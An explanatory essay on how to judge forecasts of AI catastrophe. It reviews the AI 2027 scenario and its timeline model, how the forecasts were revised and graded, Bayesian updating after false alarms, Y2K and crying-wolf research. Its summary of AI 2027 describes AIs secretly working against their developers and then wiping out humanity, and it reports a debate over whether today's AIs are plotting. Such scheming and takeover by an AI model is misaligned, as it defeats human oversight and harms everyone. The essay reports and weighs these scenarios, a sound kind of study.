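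In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026 and become especially good at writing code. By early 2026 they are speeding up progress in AI software by 50%. In early 2027 they almost fully automate coding, and China steals the leading American model. The AIs then repeatedly improve themselves, passing human ability in mid-2027 and becoming superintelligent, far better than the best humans at every mental task, around the end of the year. Researchers find signs that the AIs are working against them. An employee leaks the evidence to The New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

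*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the first, the committee votes to carry on, and the AIs spend 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories until they no longer need people. They then kill almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the second, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AIs safe, but a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power. The AI Futures Project team thought the first ending more likely. Lifland told Filan that they wrote the second partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

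AI 2027 puts runaway AI progress in 2027 but the catastrophe in 2030. It will therefore be wrong to say at the start of 2028 that it predicted the end of the world for 2027, even if nothing in the second half of its scenario has happened.

AI 2027 also did not present 2027 as the year by which its events would probably have happened. That was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when work on the first draft began in early 2024, but by publication he had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median was 2031. A footnote on the first page explained that their medians were somewhat later than the story, which showed "something like our mode". Alexander gave the same explanation on Astral Codex Ten on the day of the launch, and admitted that moving the story to a later year would also have been annoying. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean he saw about a 20% chance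 of AI developing that fast or faster.

The details were even less likely, since each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly. The story had to give its rogue AI some particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He said that he and his co-authors aimed for a story that was as plausible as possible given how detailed it was.

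Many readers did not notice these qualifications. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a paper critical of such warnings, treats *AI 2027* as a claim that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. It attributes the same claim to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People who remember *AI 2027* this way will count it as a failure if neither outcome has occurred by 2035, whatever its footnotes said.

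### The model behind the dates

*AI 2027* supported its story with several research papers and a computer model of when AI would take over coding. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model. He had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so he read the code.

One version of the model used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it can do 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In early 2025 the longest 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. The forecasters asked when it would reach the level needed for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a human. They disagreed widely about that level. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic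 chose six weeks.

AI 2027's timelines forecast gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth, with the time horizon doubling every four and a half months, and another 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A physicist pointed out that the faster curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, however incompetent the AI was at the start. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65, so infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. A Reddit user demonstrated the problem by shortening the starting horizon 60 billion-fold, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for the superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

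An infinite horizon makes sense in principle, since an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have one. The physicist objected that the authors had little evidence for this particular curve and had fixed the 10% with no allowance for error, even though the result depended heavily on it. One of their arguments, about the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it, pointed toward slower growth. Lifland read the critique before publication, agreed to remove that argument and made other corrections, but still disagreed with the physicist about method.

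The critique shows that the model was poor evidence for 2027, not that 2027 was wrong, and the forecast was not based on the model alone. Lifland suspected that the model contained mistakes, so his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the same forecast, expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the others did.

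The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, but its forecasts still depended heavily on the same assumption. When one user set each doubling to be as hard as the last, the date for full coding automation moved to 2042. By August 2026 the project called this a huge weakness of the method, since reasonable people disagreed about the curve and got vastly different dates from it. It added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The project took some encouragement from the similar dates all three methods gave, but it had chosen the inputs itself and admitted that it might have leaned toward its existing views without noticing.

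### Later, then sooner

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved a good deal after publication. In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. An automated coder is a lesser milestone, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give it up. The April 2026 forecasts for AGI are approximate because Kokotajlo and Lifland reported only that their medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

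| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
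| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

A median date tends to move later as time passes and nothing happens, but Lifland and Kokotajlo also had specific reasons. Lifland attributes his change in July 2025 to corrections to the model and to a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo wrote in November that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He had earlier said it was psychologically nice to have timelines getting longer again.

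Newspapers covered the new model in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, the Daily Mirror, Inc and The Washington Post ran similar stories. On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction. Several of the articles had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. Some had compared the old modal date with a new median, which makes a forecaster seem to have pushed back her prediction even if she hasn't changed her mind. They had also presented dates from the project's website as Kokotajlo's when those dates reflected Lifland's assumptions.

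Comparing medians, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI moved back about two and a half years in nine months, from 2028 to the end of 2030. That is a substantial change, and the newspapers were right that he now expected AGI later. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new modal date. They had also written to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

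Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had improved its measurements, and the newest models had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months, not every five and a half as he had said before. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change was a judgement about one product, and another forecaster might not have made it.

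After this update, Kokotajlo's date for AGI was only about a year later than it had been when *AI 2027* came out, while Lifland's was still about two years later. Kokotajlo had reversed most of his move to a later date less than a year after making it. Someone who read only the January headlines would miss this and think that both men had backed down.

By August 2026 the forecasters had moved their dates slightly earlier again. They also announced that their forecasts now assumed AI would develop as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it. That assumption makes sense for people trying to persuade governments to intervene, but it will make the forecasts harder to score. If governments do slow AI down and AGI comes late, nobody will know whether the original date was right.

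### How far behind schedule is the scenario?

*AI 2027* includes many numbers so that its predictions could be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first results in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each number, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, and they put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

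They could have reported a better grade. A simple average over the individual predictions came to 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, and they did not want one subject to dominate. The results for other subjects varied widely:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
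| Leading AI company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Whether coding time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on the comparison. They grew at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters' model implied for a 2027 arrival, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Their description of AI agents as impressive, unreliable and increasingly useful to programmers held up well, though much of it was already true when they wrote it.

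This was a self-assessment, so outside opinions are useful. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, was more generous and put reality only about a month behind the story. A reader of the official grades was surprised that they put progress as high as 65%, because it had felt slower to him.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and used about 75% as its working figure. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. Nobody has evidence about the pace of the scenario's later years, when AIs build robots and factories, but if 75% held there too, the deaths it puts in mid-2030 would come around 2032.

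A single figure for pace also treats every shortfall as a delay, even when the predicted event may never happen. In the scenario, China's leaders merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and make computing power a priority. The authors admit that this does not seem to have happened. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, and they doubt that it is. They call their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, although they suspect that they chose a poor survey to measure it.

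All these grades concern how capable, profitable and prominent AI has become. *AI 2027* is a warning because it claims that the AIs will secretly acquire goals of their own and eventually act on them, and most of that is set in 2027 or later. A high grade for revenue and coding makes the scenario's schedule more believable, but it provides very little evidence about whether the AIs would want to kill anyone.

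### The dates that are still to come

*AI 2027* has not missed the date in its title, because 2027 has not begun. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, forecast AGI by 2027 in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In mid-2026, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* marked that forecast as open, with 18 months left. It marked as wrong his expectation that secret methods would give American companies a lasting advantage, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

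None of the examples critics usually cite is a warning that gave a date for an AI catastrophe and has already proved wrong. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the best-known dates only begin to arrive in the next fifteen months. *AI 2027* said it would be difficult to know by the end of 2026 whether runaway progress would start in 2027.

Kokotajlo has said he expects people to call him discredited in 2028. When a reader asked in 2025 whether he and his colleagues had believed the date or just wanted to frighten people, he answered that he had thought the timeline was that short. He then gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028.

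Other readers were already arguing about what to conclude in 2028. One thought that if the world still looked much as it did in 2025, people who had worried because of *AI 2027* should calm down and reconsider. Another had a median of 2030 to 2032 and expected to feel in 2028 that only a few years were left, unless something had clearly blocked progress. They disagree less than it seems, because the first was imagining that AI would barely improve, which the progress of 2026 has already made unlikely. A 2028 in which AI writes nearly all software, but the superintelligence of the story has not appeared and nobody has died, would be harder to interpret. *AI 2027* would have been wrong about the year but roughly right about the direction of AI progress, and its warning about what the AIs would do would still be untested.

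## How far should a warning that did not come true lower trust?

If 2028 begins without the runaway AI progress of *AI 2027*, people who trusted its authors should trust them somewhat less. How much less depends on how likely they had said it was. Someone who calls an event 20% likely expects it not to happen, so she should lose little trust when it doesn't, and much less than if she had called it 90% likely.

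Probability theory makes this exact, through a method called Bayesian updating. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p of happening by some date, and a sceptic gives it a lower probability, q. A listener starts with some odds that the forecaster's view is the right one. If the date passes and the event hasn't happened, he should change those odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − p) / (1 − q)

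The forecaster gave a quiet outcome probability 1 − p, and the sceptic gave it a higher probability, 1 − q. A quiet outcome therefore raises the odds in favour of the sceptic's view, and it raises them more when the two disagreed more.

Suppose the listener starts with a 50% chance that the forecaster is right (even odds), and the sceptic gives the predicted event a 2% chance. If the forecaster said 20% and the event does not happen, the odds that the forecaster is right fall to 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82 to 1, a probability of 45%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

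| What failed to happen | Chance that the forecaster's view is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One event she called 20% likely | 45% |
| Three independent events she called 20% likely | 35% |
| One event she called 90% likely | 9% |

About eleven misses at 20% lower trust as much as one miss at 90%. If the event happens, the listener multiplies the odds by p/q, which is 10 in this example, so one correct warning makes up for about eleven false ones.

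Only separate misses should count. Someone who gives the same 20% forecast for 2027 in three interviews has missed only once if the emergency does not arrive, and ten people who took their 20% from the same report have not made ten independent forecasts.

Many warnings don't include a probability, so the listener has to guess one. If the forecaster meant 20% but the listener assumed about 90%, the listener will cut his trust in the forecaster to 9% when it should be 45%. The villagers in Woods's parable make this mistake with the boy's 5% warning.

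### Warnings that come too early

A cautious person may warn many times before the danger arrives. Scott Alexander defends such people in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024). He imagines a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor tells him not to go higher, but he takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, and is fine both times. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

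The doctor said only that 100 mg might kill the patient, not that it would. Alexander thinks critics of AI safety often reason like the patient. In his account, opponents of California's SB 1047 said that safety advocates had panicked about models trained with 10^23 operations and then 10^24, and that both had turned out safe. So they saw no reason to listen to the same people about 10^25.

Alexander does not think this defence works for everyone. He invents a pundit, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. They win several times and democracy survives. The drug gets more dangerous as the dose rises, and an old man becomes more likely to die each year, but American democracy does not have to end eventually, and it does not become more likely to end with each election. Penny's listeners should start with their own estimate of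 the risk, raise it if they think she knows something they don't, and go back to their original estimate as her predictions fail.

A warning that did not come true should lower trust more when the person giving it was more confident. Suppose a listener thinks the risk at each election is close to zero, Penny says it is 90%, and he thinks they are equally likely to be right. He should start with an estimate of 45%. Alexander calculates that after three safe elections, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, three safe elections would hardly count against her.

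Alexander groups AI with the drug. He says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists, so the only question is when it will become dangerous. That is hard to deny, but an AI that can help terrorists is far less dangerous than one that kills everyone, and it's possible that no AI will ever do the second thing, however capable it becomes. His argument shows that people should keep checking for danger as AI improves, but not that they will eventually find the particular danger Yudkowsky expects.

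The risk might not even rise as AIs become more capable. One reader of the essay thought that people who have practised stopping bad actors with weaker AIs could probably handle a stronger one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of an AI company, make a similar argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. They expect this to continue, since AIs will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that engineers can only practise on AIs too weak to take over, and that whatever they learn must then work the first time on one that could. Each harmless generation is a reason to worry less about the next if Barnett and colleagues are right, but not if Yudkowsky and Soares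 are.

### How many misses can it excuse?

Another reader asked Alexander how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. It's a good question, because the doctor could keep saying "maybe the next one" forever. Alexander writes that a warning of this kind "doesn't count as a failed prediction", which, taken literally, would excuse any number of misses.

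His own arithmetic gives a better answer. He considers people who feared that sending new weapons to Ukraine might lead Vladimir Putin to use a nuclear weapon. Suppose that under one theory each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, that under another it has no chance, and that a listener starts out thinking the two theories equally likely. After three weapons without a nuclear attack, the probability of the first theory falls only to 48.5%, but after fifty such warnings that did not come true, it would be 27%.

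Someone who is almost certain that an event is coming can still work out when to stop expecting it. One reader gave the example of a person who is 99% sure that something will happen within the next 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. The table shows how confident he should be as the days pass without it.

| Days without the event | Chance that it ever happens | Chance that it happens tomorrow |
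|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |

As days pass without the event, the person waiting becomes less sure that it is coming at all, but has more reason to expect it tomorrow. This supports both the sceptic, who counts the long wait against the theory, and the person who gave the warning, who says that the next day is more dangerous than the last. For the first 500 days, though, the event's absence counts for very little against the theory, and after 1,000 days it rules the theory out.

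The calculation works only because he said "within 1,000 days" at the start. Alexander wrote that if Fidel Castro had lived to 110, this should hardly have made anyone think he was immortal, but that 150 would have been different. We know this because we have records of how long people live. Nobody has such records for AI, and it isn't even clear whether to measure the approach of danger in years, computing power or something else. People who warn about AI therefore have to say in advance how likely the danger is to arrive by a given point. The writer who searched for failed predictions did so when she set her own side a ten-year deadline. Listeners are right to be suspicious of a forecaster who replaces her forecast after each quiet year, because she has no such limit.

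Some theories hold that AI becomes dangerous only above a level of ability it hasn't reached. On such a theory the chance of catastrophe this year is close to zero, just as it is for the sceptic, so a year without one barely changes the odds between the two views. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory like this could never be shown wrong. They think that if Yudkowsky and Soares understand where AI is heading, they should be able to make predictions about today's AIs. The obvious prediction, they say, was that some AIs would already be plotting against people, and it had mostly failed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour is little evidence of what an AI would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

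The comparison is a little unfair, since we know much more about colleagues and cookies than about the motives of AIs. But they are right that someone nearly certain of a catastrophe should be able to say what we will see before it. In an online debate about the same complaint, a defender of the warnings replied that it applies to both sides. People who expect very capable AI to turn out well have also made few predictions that the pessimists would dispute, so the years without a catastrophe have not confirmed their theory either. He is right about that, but it leaves listeners at the odds they started with, which is a problem for anyone who claims to be 99% sure.

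### When is a false alarm worth its cost?

A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably turn out to be false. Meteorologists compare the cost of responding, C, with the average loss from doing nothing, pL, where L is the loss that the response would prevent and p is the probability that it would otherwise occur. A warning is worth giving when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

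Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the cost-loss rule to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a false alarm costs $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, the village loses $600. The cost of a false alarm is 10% of that loss, so the boy should call whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. If he were never more than 10% sure, nine out of ten of his calls would be false and the villagers would still do well to come every time. In the fable, they stopped coming when only about two thirds of his calls had been false.

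The same rule gives Grace's figure of ninety-nine false alarms. In her example, losing the flock is as bad as making a hundred trips up the hill, so ninety-nine wasted trips and one useful one break even. For the neighbours in the reply to her, losing the flock is only as bad as making ten trips, so they break even at nine false alarms. The shepherd may therefore be right to call a twentieth time while the neighbours may be right to stay at home, but then nobody will come if the twenty-first call is about a real wolf.

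If the boy who cried wolf shouts the same word when the chance of a wolf is 2% as when it is 60%, his neighbours can't tell the calls apart. If most of his calls are near 2%, the average call is not worth a trip, and they will ignore the 60% one as well. He could shout the probability instead, which would let each neighbour decide whether to come, though real listeners may not use numbers this way.

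If the boy can only shout "wolf", he may do better to wait for stronger evidence than the simple rule requires. Roulston and Smith calculated how much stronger. In their simplest model, the boy sees every probability of a wolf equally often, and the share of villagers who respond equals the probability at which he starts calling. If he starts calling at 10%, for example, 10% of them come. When a trip takes almost no effort, under the simple rule he should call at the slightest sign, but in this model nobody would then come. The damage he prevents is proportional to x(1 − x²), where x is the probability at which he starts calling, and is largest when x is about 58%. The UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

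With more patient villagers, and a trip that cost a hundredth of the possible loss, the best threshold was about 30%. That is thirty times what the simple rule recommends, and it cut the village's average costs by more than half. But when strong evidence was rare and the villagers were very intolerant of false alarms, waiting reduced average costs by less than 5%, because a boy who waits until he is almost certain hardly ever gets to call. Warnings of AI catastrophe seem closer to this second case, since near-certain evidence might arrive only when it was too late to act. The model therefore seems to give people who warn about AI little reason to save their credibility until they are surer. Roulston and Smith also chose their curves for illustration and admitted that little was known about how compliance really depends on false alarms.

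The rule works poorly when the loss is enormous. If L is human extinction, C/L is tiny for almost any response, so the rule seems to require action on every prediction of extinction, however implausible. But people can choose between modest and drastic responses. When scientists realised that a large asteroid could devastate the Earth, governments paid for surveys of the sky, which were cheap compared with moving people underground, and the surveys showed that the risk was small. Similarly, a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe could easily justify funding tests and research, but people could still disagree about whether to halt development, because a halt might also delay new medicines or give a rival country the lead.

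### Why an honest date keeps moving

When a forecaster's dates move later as the years go by, some of that movement is what an honest forecaster should report, though people often laugh at it. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the start of 2030 and 80% by the start of 2040. Her median date, the start of 2030, is five years away.

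Now suppose that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027 and that she has learned nothing else. The 20% she put on the first three years is ruled out, so she divides each remaining probability by 80%. She had put 30% on the period between the end of 2027 and the start of 2030, so the chance of arrival by the start of 2030 is now 30/80, or 37.5%. Her new chance reaches 50% when her original running total reaches 60%, which is the 20 points ruled out plus half of the remaining 80. On a straight line between her figures for 2030 and 2040, that happens about a third of the way through 2033.

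Her median has moved more than three years later, and she still puts AGI about five years away, but she hasn't changed her mind about anything. In 2025 she could have announced exactly what she would say in 2028 if AGI hadn't arrived. She also had no reason to expect her probability of AGI by the original median date to fall on average. There was a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, which would raise that probability to 100%, and an 80% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower it to 37.5%. The weighted average is the 50% she started with.

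Three years without AGI should still lower a listener's trust in the forecaster somewhat. If a sceptic had given AGI a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a listener who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the forecaster's view a 45% chance. He should not lower it again because her median has moved, since the new date follows from the same three years he has already counted.

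In this example, the median moves about 1.1 years later for every year without AGI. A date that moves much faster needs another explanation. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later in nine months of 2025. If his forecast had this shape, the passage of time alone would account for less than one of those years. He said progress had been slower than he expected. The honest forecaster's chance of AGI by 2040 has also fallen, from 80% to 75%. Someone who keeps saying "five years away" without becoming any less sure that AGI will come at all is not taking the wait into account.

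### When a warning prevents the disaster

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. The usual example is Y2K, the problem of two-digit years in 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. According to Newsday, John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, told Congress soon afterwards that he knew of nobody working on the problem who doubted they had avoided a major risk.

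The updating formula can handle this, as long as p is the forecaster's probability of disaster given what people actually did. Suppose, to use invented figures, that she put the chance of serious failures at 60% without repairs and 3% with them, while a sceptic said 2% either way. In a country that made the repairs, a quiet New Year hardly changes the odds between their views, because both expected one. In a country that didn't, it should lower confidence in her view from 50% to about 29%. So the evidence about the Y2K warnings has to come mostly from people who did little to prepare.

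Italy was the best-known case of a country that prepared little for Y2K. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) recounts that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that Italians repaired only their most critical systems. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries around the New Year, but little went wrong in any of them. Small businesses that had made no preparations also reopened without serious trouble. Quiggin, an economist, concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted and that organisations should have fixed most systems only when they failed. He was defending his own forecast, but he had made it publicly in 1999, before the outcome was known.

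Even people who had worked on the repairs found it hard to explain why the Y2K bug did so little damage. "That question is plaguing all of us," a Morgan Stanley representative said in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. Meadows (2000) wrote in a January column that the self-congratulatory explanation, that the repairs had worked, lost all credibility as midnight passed through Asia and Russia.

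Defenders of the repairs do have answers. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software companies sent their corrections all over the world, so people who did nothing benefited from others' work. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that other countries had done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and that many had set their clocks back. The committee also thought some failures had gone unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about theirs.

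Quiggin was not persuaded that Italy had benefited from repairs made in other countries. The experts had said that organisations must check enormous numbers of individual devices, and a programmer in America could not check a lift in Italy. He also asked why Australia had not saved its money by relying on other countries' repairs, if that worked.

Failures that happened before 2000 are better evidence for the repairs. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes how the car maker Chrysler tested one of its plants by setting the clocks forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. At an aluminium plant, a mistake in counting the days of a leap year stopped the control systems at the end of 1996 and damaged equipment. Thomas ran the Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte, which profited from the alarm, but these failures don't depend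 on his opinion. They show that the faults were real, though their effects were far less severe than the collapse of civilisation that some people predicted.

The warning was probably sound for old business software and badly exaggerated for the chips inside lifts, power stations and other equipment. The Senate Special Committee reported that experts had expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but that tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. The timing of those tests also narrows the committee's disagreement with Quiggin, because the committee defended the spending based on what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999, while Quiggin thought the evidence had become decisive by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999. When no critical system was reported to have failed, people should have expected far less trouble in 2000, but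 the repair programmes carried on.

Quiggin has a good explanation for why they did. A manager who argued for waiting would save some money if he was right and take the blame if anything broke. A manager who argued for repairing everything risked very little, because he could say that a quiet New Year proved the repairs had worked. People who warn about AI will be able to say something similar if governments restrict it and no catastrophe follows. They might be right, but a dangerous AI would probably not stay inside the country that built it, so there may be no comparison country like Italy. Testing for the failure before the predicted date, as Chrysler did, would give better evidence.

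### Judging speakers as a group

According to The Conversation, people who deny climate change or oppose vaccines often cite Y2K as proof that experts can't be trusted. This is a bad argument because climate scientists and doctors had nothing to do with repairing computers, but a listener who can't tell experts apart may have no better option than to judge them together.

Suppose one person gave an AI catastrophe a 90% chance of happening by a certain date, another gave it 20%, and a sceptic gave it 2%. The date then passed without a catastrophe. A listener who initially thought each speaker as likely to be right as the sceptic, and who remembers who said what, should now give the bold speaker's view a 9% chance of being right and the careful speaker's 45%. If he hears a new warning from one of them but doesn't know which, he should give that speaker's view 27%, halfway between the two. The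 careful speaker therefore loses 18 points because of the bold speaker's mistake, and the bold speaker gains 18. If three quarters of the speakers he hears are bold, the figure falls to 18%. Confident people tend to get more attention, so listeners may think the group is much bolder than it is.

The listener has acted reasonably given what he knows, but he could do better by finding out who is talking. Alexander describes making a similar mistake himself. Republicans had claimed in 2020 and again in 2022 that Joe Biden had dementia, and each time Biden gave a good public performance. When people raised the subject in 2024, Alexander dismissed it because they had already discredited themselves. He still thinks the party was repeating the accusation at every election to see whether people would believe it. But plenty of sincere people were worried too, and the risk did not depend on what any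 of them said. He puts the chance that a man of Biden's age develops dementia at about 4% a year, so there was roughly an 8% chance that Biden had developed it in the two years since Alexander last considered the question.

Judging people together makes sense when they rely on the same reasoning. If AGI is late because the trend in METR's time horizons breaks down, everyone who based a forecast on that trend should lose some trust, including those who gave later dates. Russell's view that advanced AI would be dangerous whenever it arrived does not depend on the trend, so it should lose none. Critics often don't check whether the people they judge together share the same reasoning. Barnett and colleagues say that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text that unites it, and then choose to answer the book by Yudkowsky and Soares because it comes closest. Their objections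 may succeed against the book, but they would not apply to someone who puts the risk at 10% for other reasons.

Growth in the number of people giving a warning can also be informative. Each quiet year counts against a person who repeats the same warning annually. But if one person warns this year, two the next and ten the year after, something may be convincing people who were not convinced before. A listener who thinks of them all as "the doomers" will miss that growth.

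## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

The updating formula gives the amount of trust a reasonable listener should withdraw after a failed warning, but real listeners may withdraw more, less, or none. Researchers call it a crying-wolf effect when earlier false alarms make people believe later warnings less or respond to them more weakly. Laboratory experiments usually find this effect. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from studies of people who live with tornado warnings, and those studies contradict each other.

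### Cancelled shocks and unreliable alarms

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, ran the best-known early experiments and collected them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. He found fairly consistently that they were less afraid the second time. In some versions, the volunteers also had three minutes to protect themselves, during which they received three successive warnings, but most of those who took protection did so as soon as the first warning began.

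Breznitz thought this timing might explain how fear and protective behaviour were related, so in his next experiment he put people under time pressure. The timing probably matters outside the laboratory too. An earlier false alarm should matter less to people who wait before deciding, because they can look for other signs of danger, while people who decide at the first warning have little to go on except the record of whoever gives it.

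Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that engineers usually set alarms in factories, aircraft and hospitals to go off at the slightest deviation from normal, because missing a real emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. As a result, most of the alarms are false. In the experiments they review, operators who experienced many false alarms trusted the system less, took longer to respond and responded less often.

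James Bliss, a psychologist who studies alarms, found in 1995 that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think a real emergency is. This can lead to greater losses than responding to every alarm. Suppose that a quarter of alarms are real, and that responding to any alarm loses 1 unit while ignoring a real one loses 10. Someone who always responds loses 1 unit per alarm, and someone who never responds loses 2.5 on average. Someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms, to match their reliability, loses about 2.1 on average, more than twice as much as by always responding.

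Wiczorek and Meyer also ran their own experiment, which showed that how much people rely on an alarm does not closely match how reliable it is. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University looked at pictures of vertical bars and decided which ones represented faulty products. A computer then gave them advice that was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the rest. A student working alone would have been right about 80% of the time. Students who got the more accurate advice relied on it too little, while the others relied on theirs even though they would have done at least as well by ignoring it.

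Some of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right. This led them to trust the better adviser more and improved their results, but students still used the worse one. So people can regain trust in a good source when they see its successes as well as its failures. The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because each student saw 200 pictures with the computer's help, after 80 for practice, and half of the products really were faulty. Few people get that much experience with any disaster warning.

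Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, a master's thesis in psychology, found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms they perceived as urgent, and that urgency reduced the damage done by false alarms. A cockpit designer can reserve the urgent voice for the worst emergencies, but nobody has that control over a public debate, where the advantage presumably disappears if every speaker sounds urgent.

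Fear and action do not always decline together after false alarms, although they did in Breznitz's experiments. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent the public an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Researchers at UC Irvine (2019) found that many people's anxiety lingered for days after they learned there was no missile. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, a warning siren has gone off by mistake many times. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident now leaves town every Wednesday, when the siren is due for its weekly test. She said another alarm would probably still have given her a rush of panic, but she would have waited to find out whether it was real. A poll that finds people are still worried about a danger therefore cannot show that they would do anything about it.

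### What counts as a false alarm?

The US National Weather Service issues each tornado warning for a particular area and period, and records whether a tornado appeared. Its false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + hits)

If a county gets 20 tornado warnings and a tornado follows 5 of them, the false alarm ratio is 15/20, or 75%. In a 2007 paper on false alarms and close calls, Barnes and colleagues gave the national ratio for 2003 as 76%, and later estimates are still about 75%.

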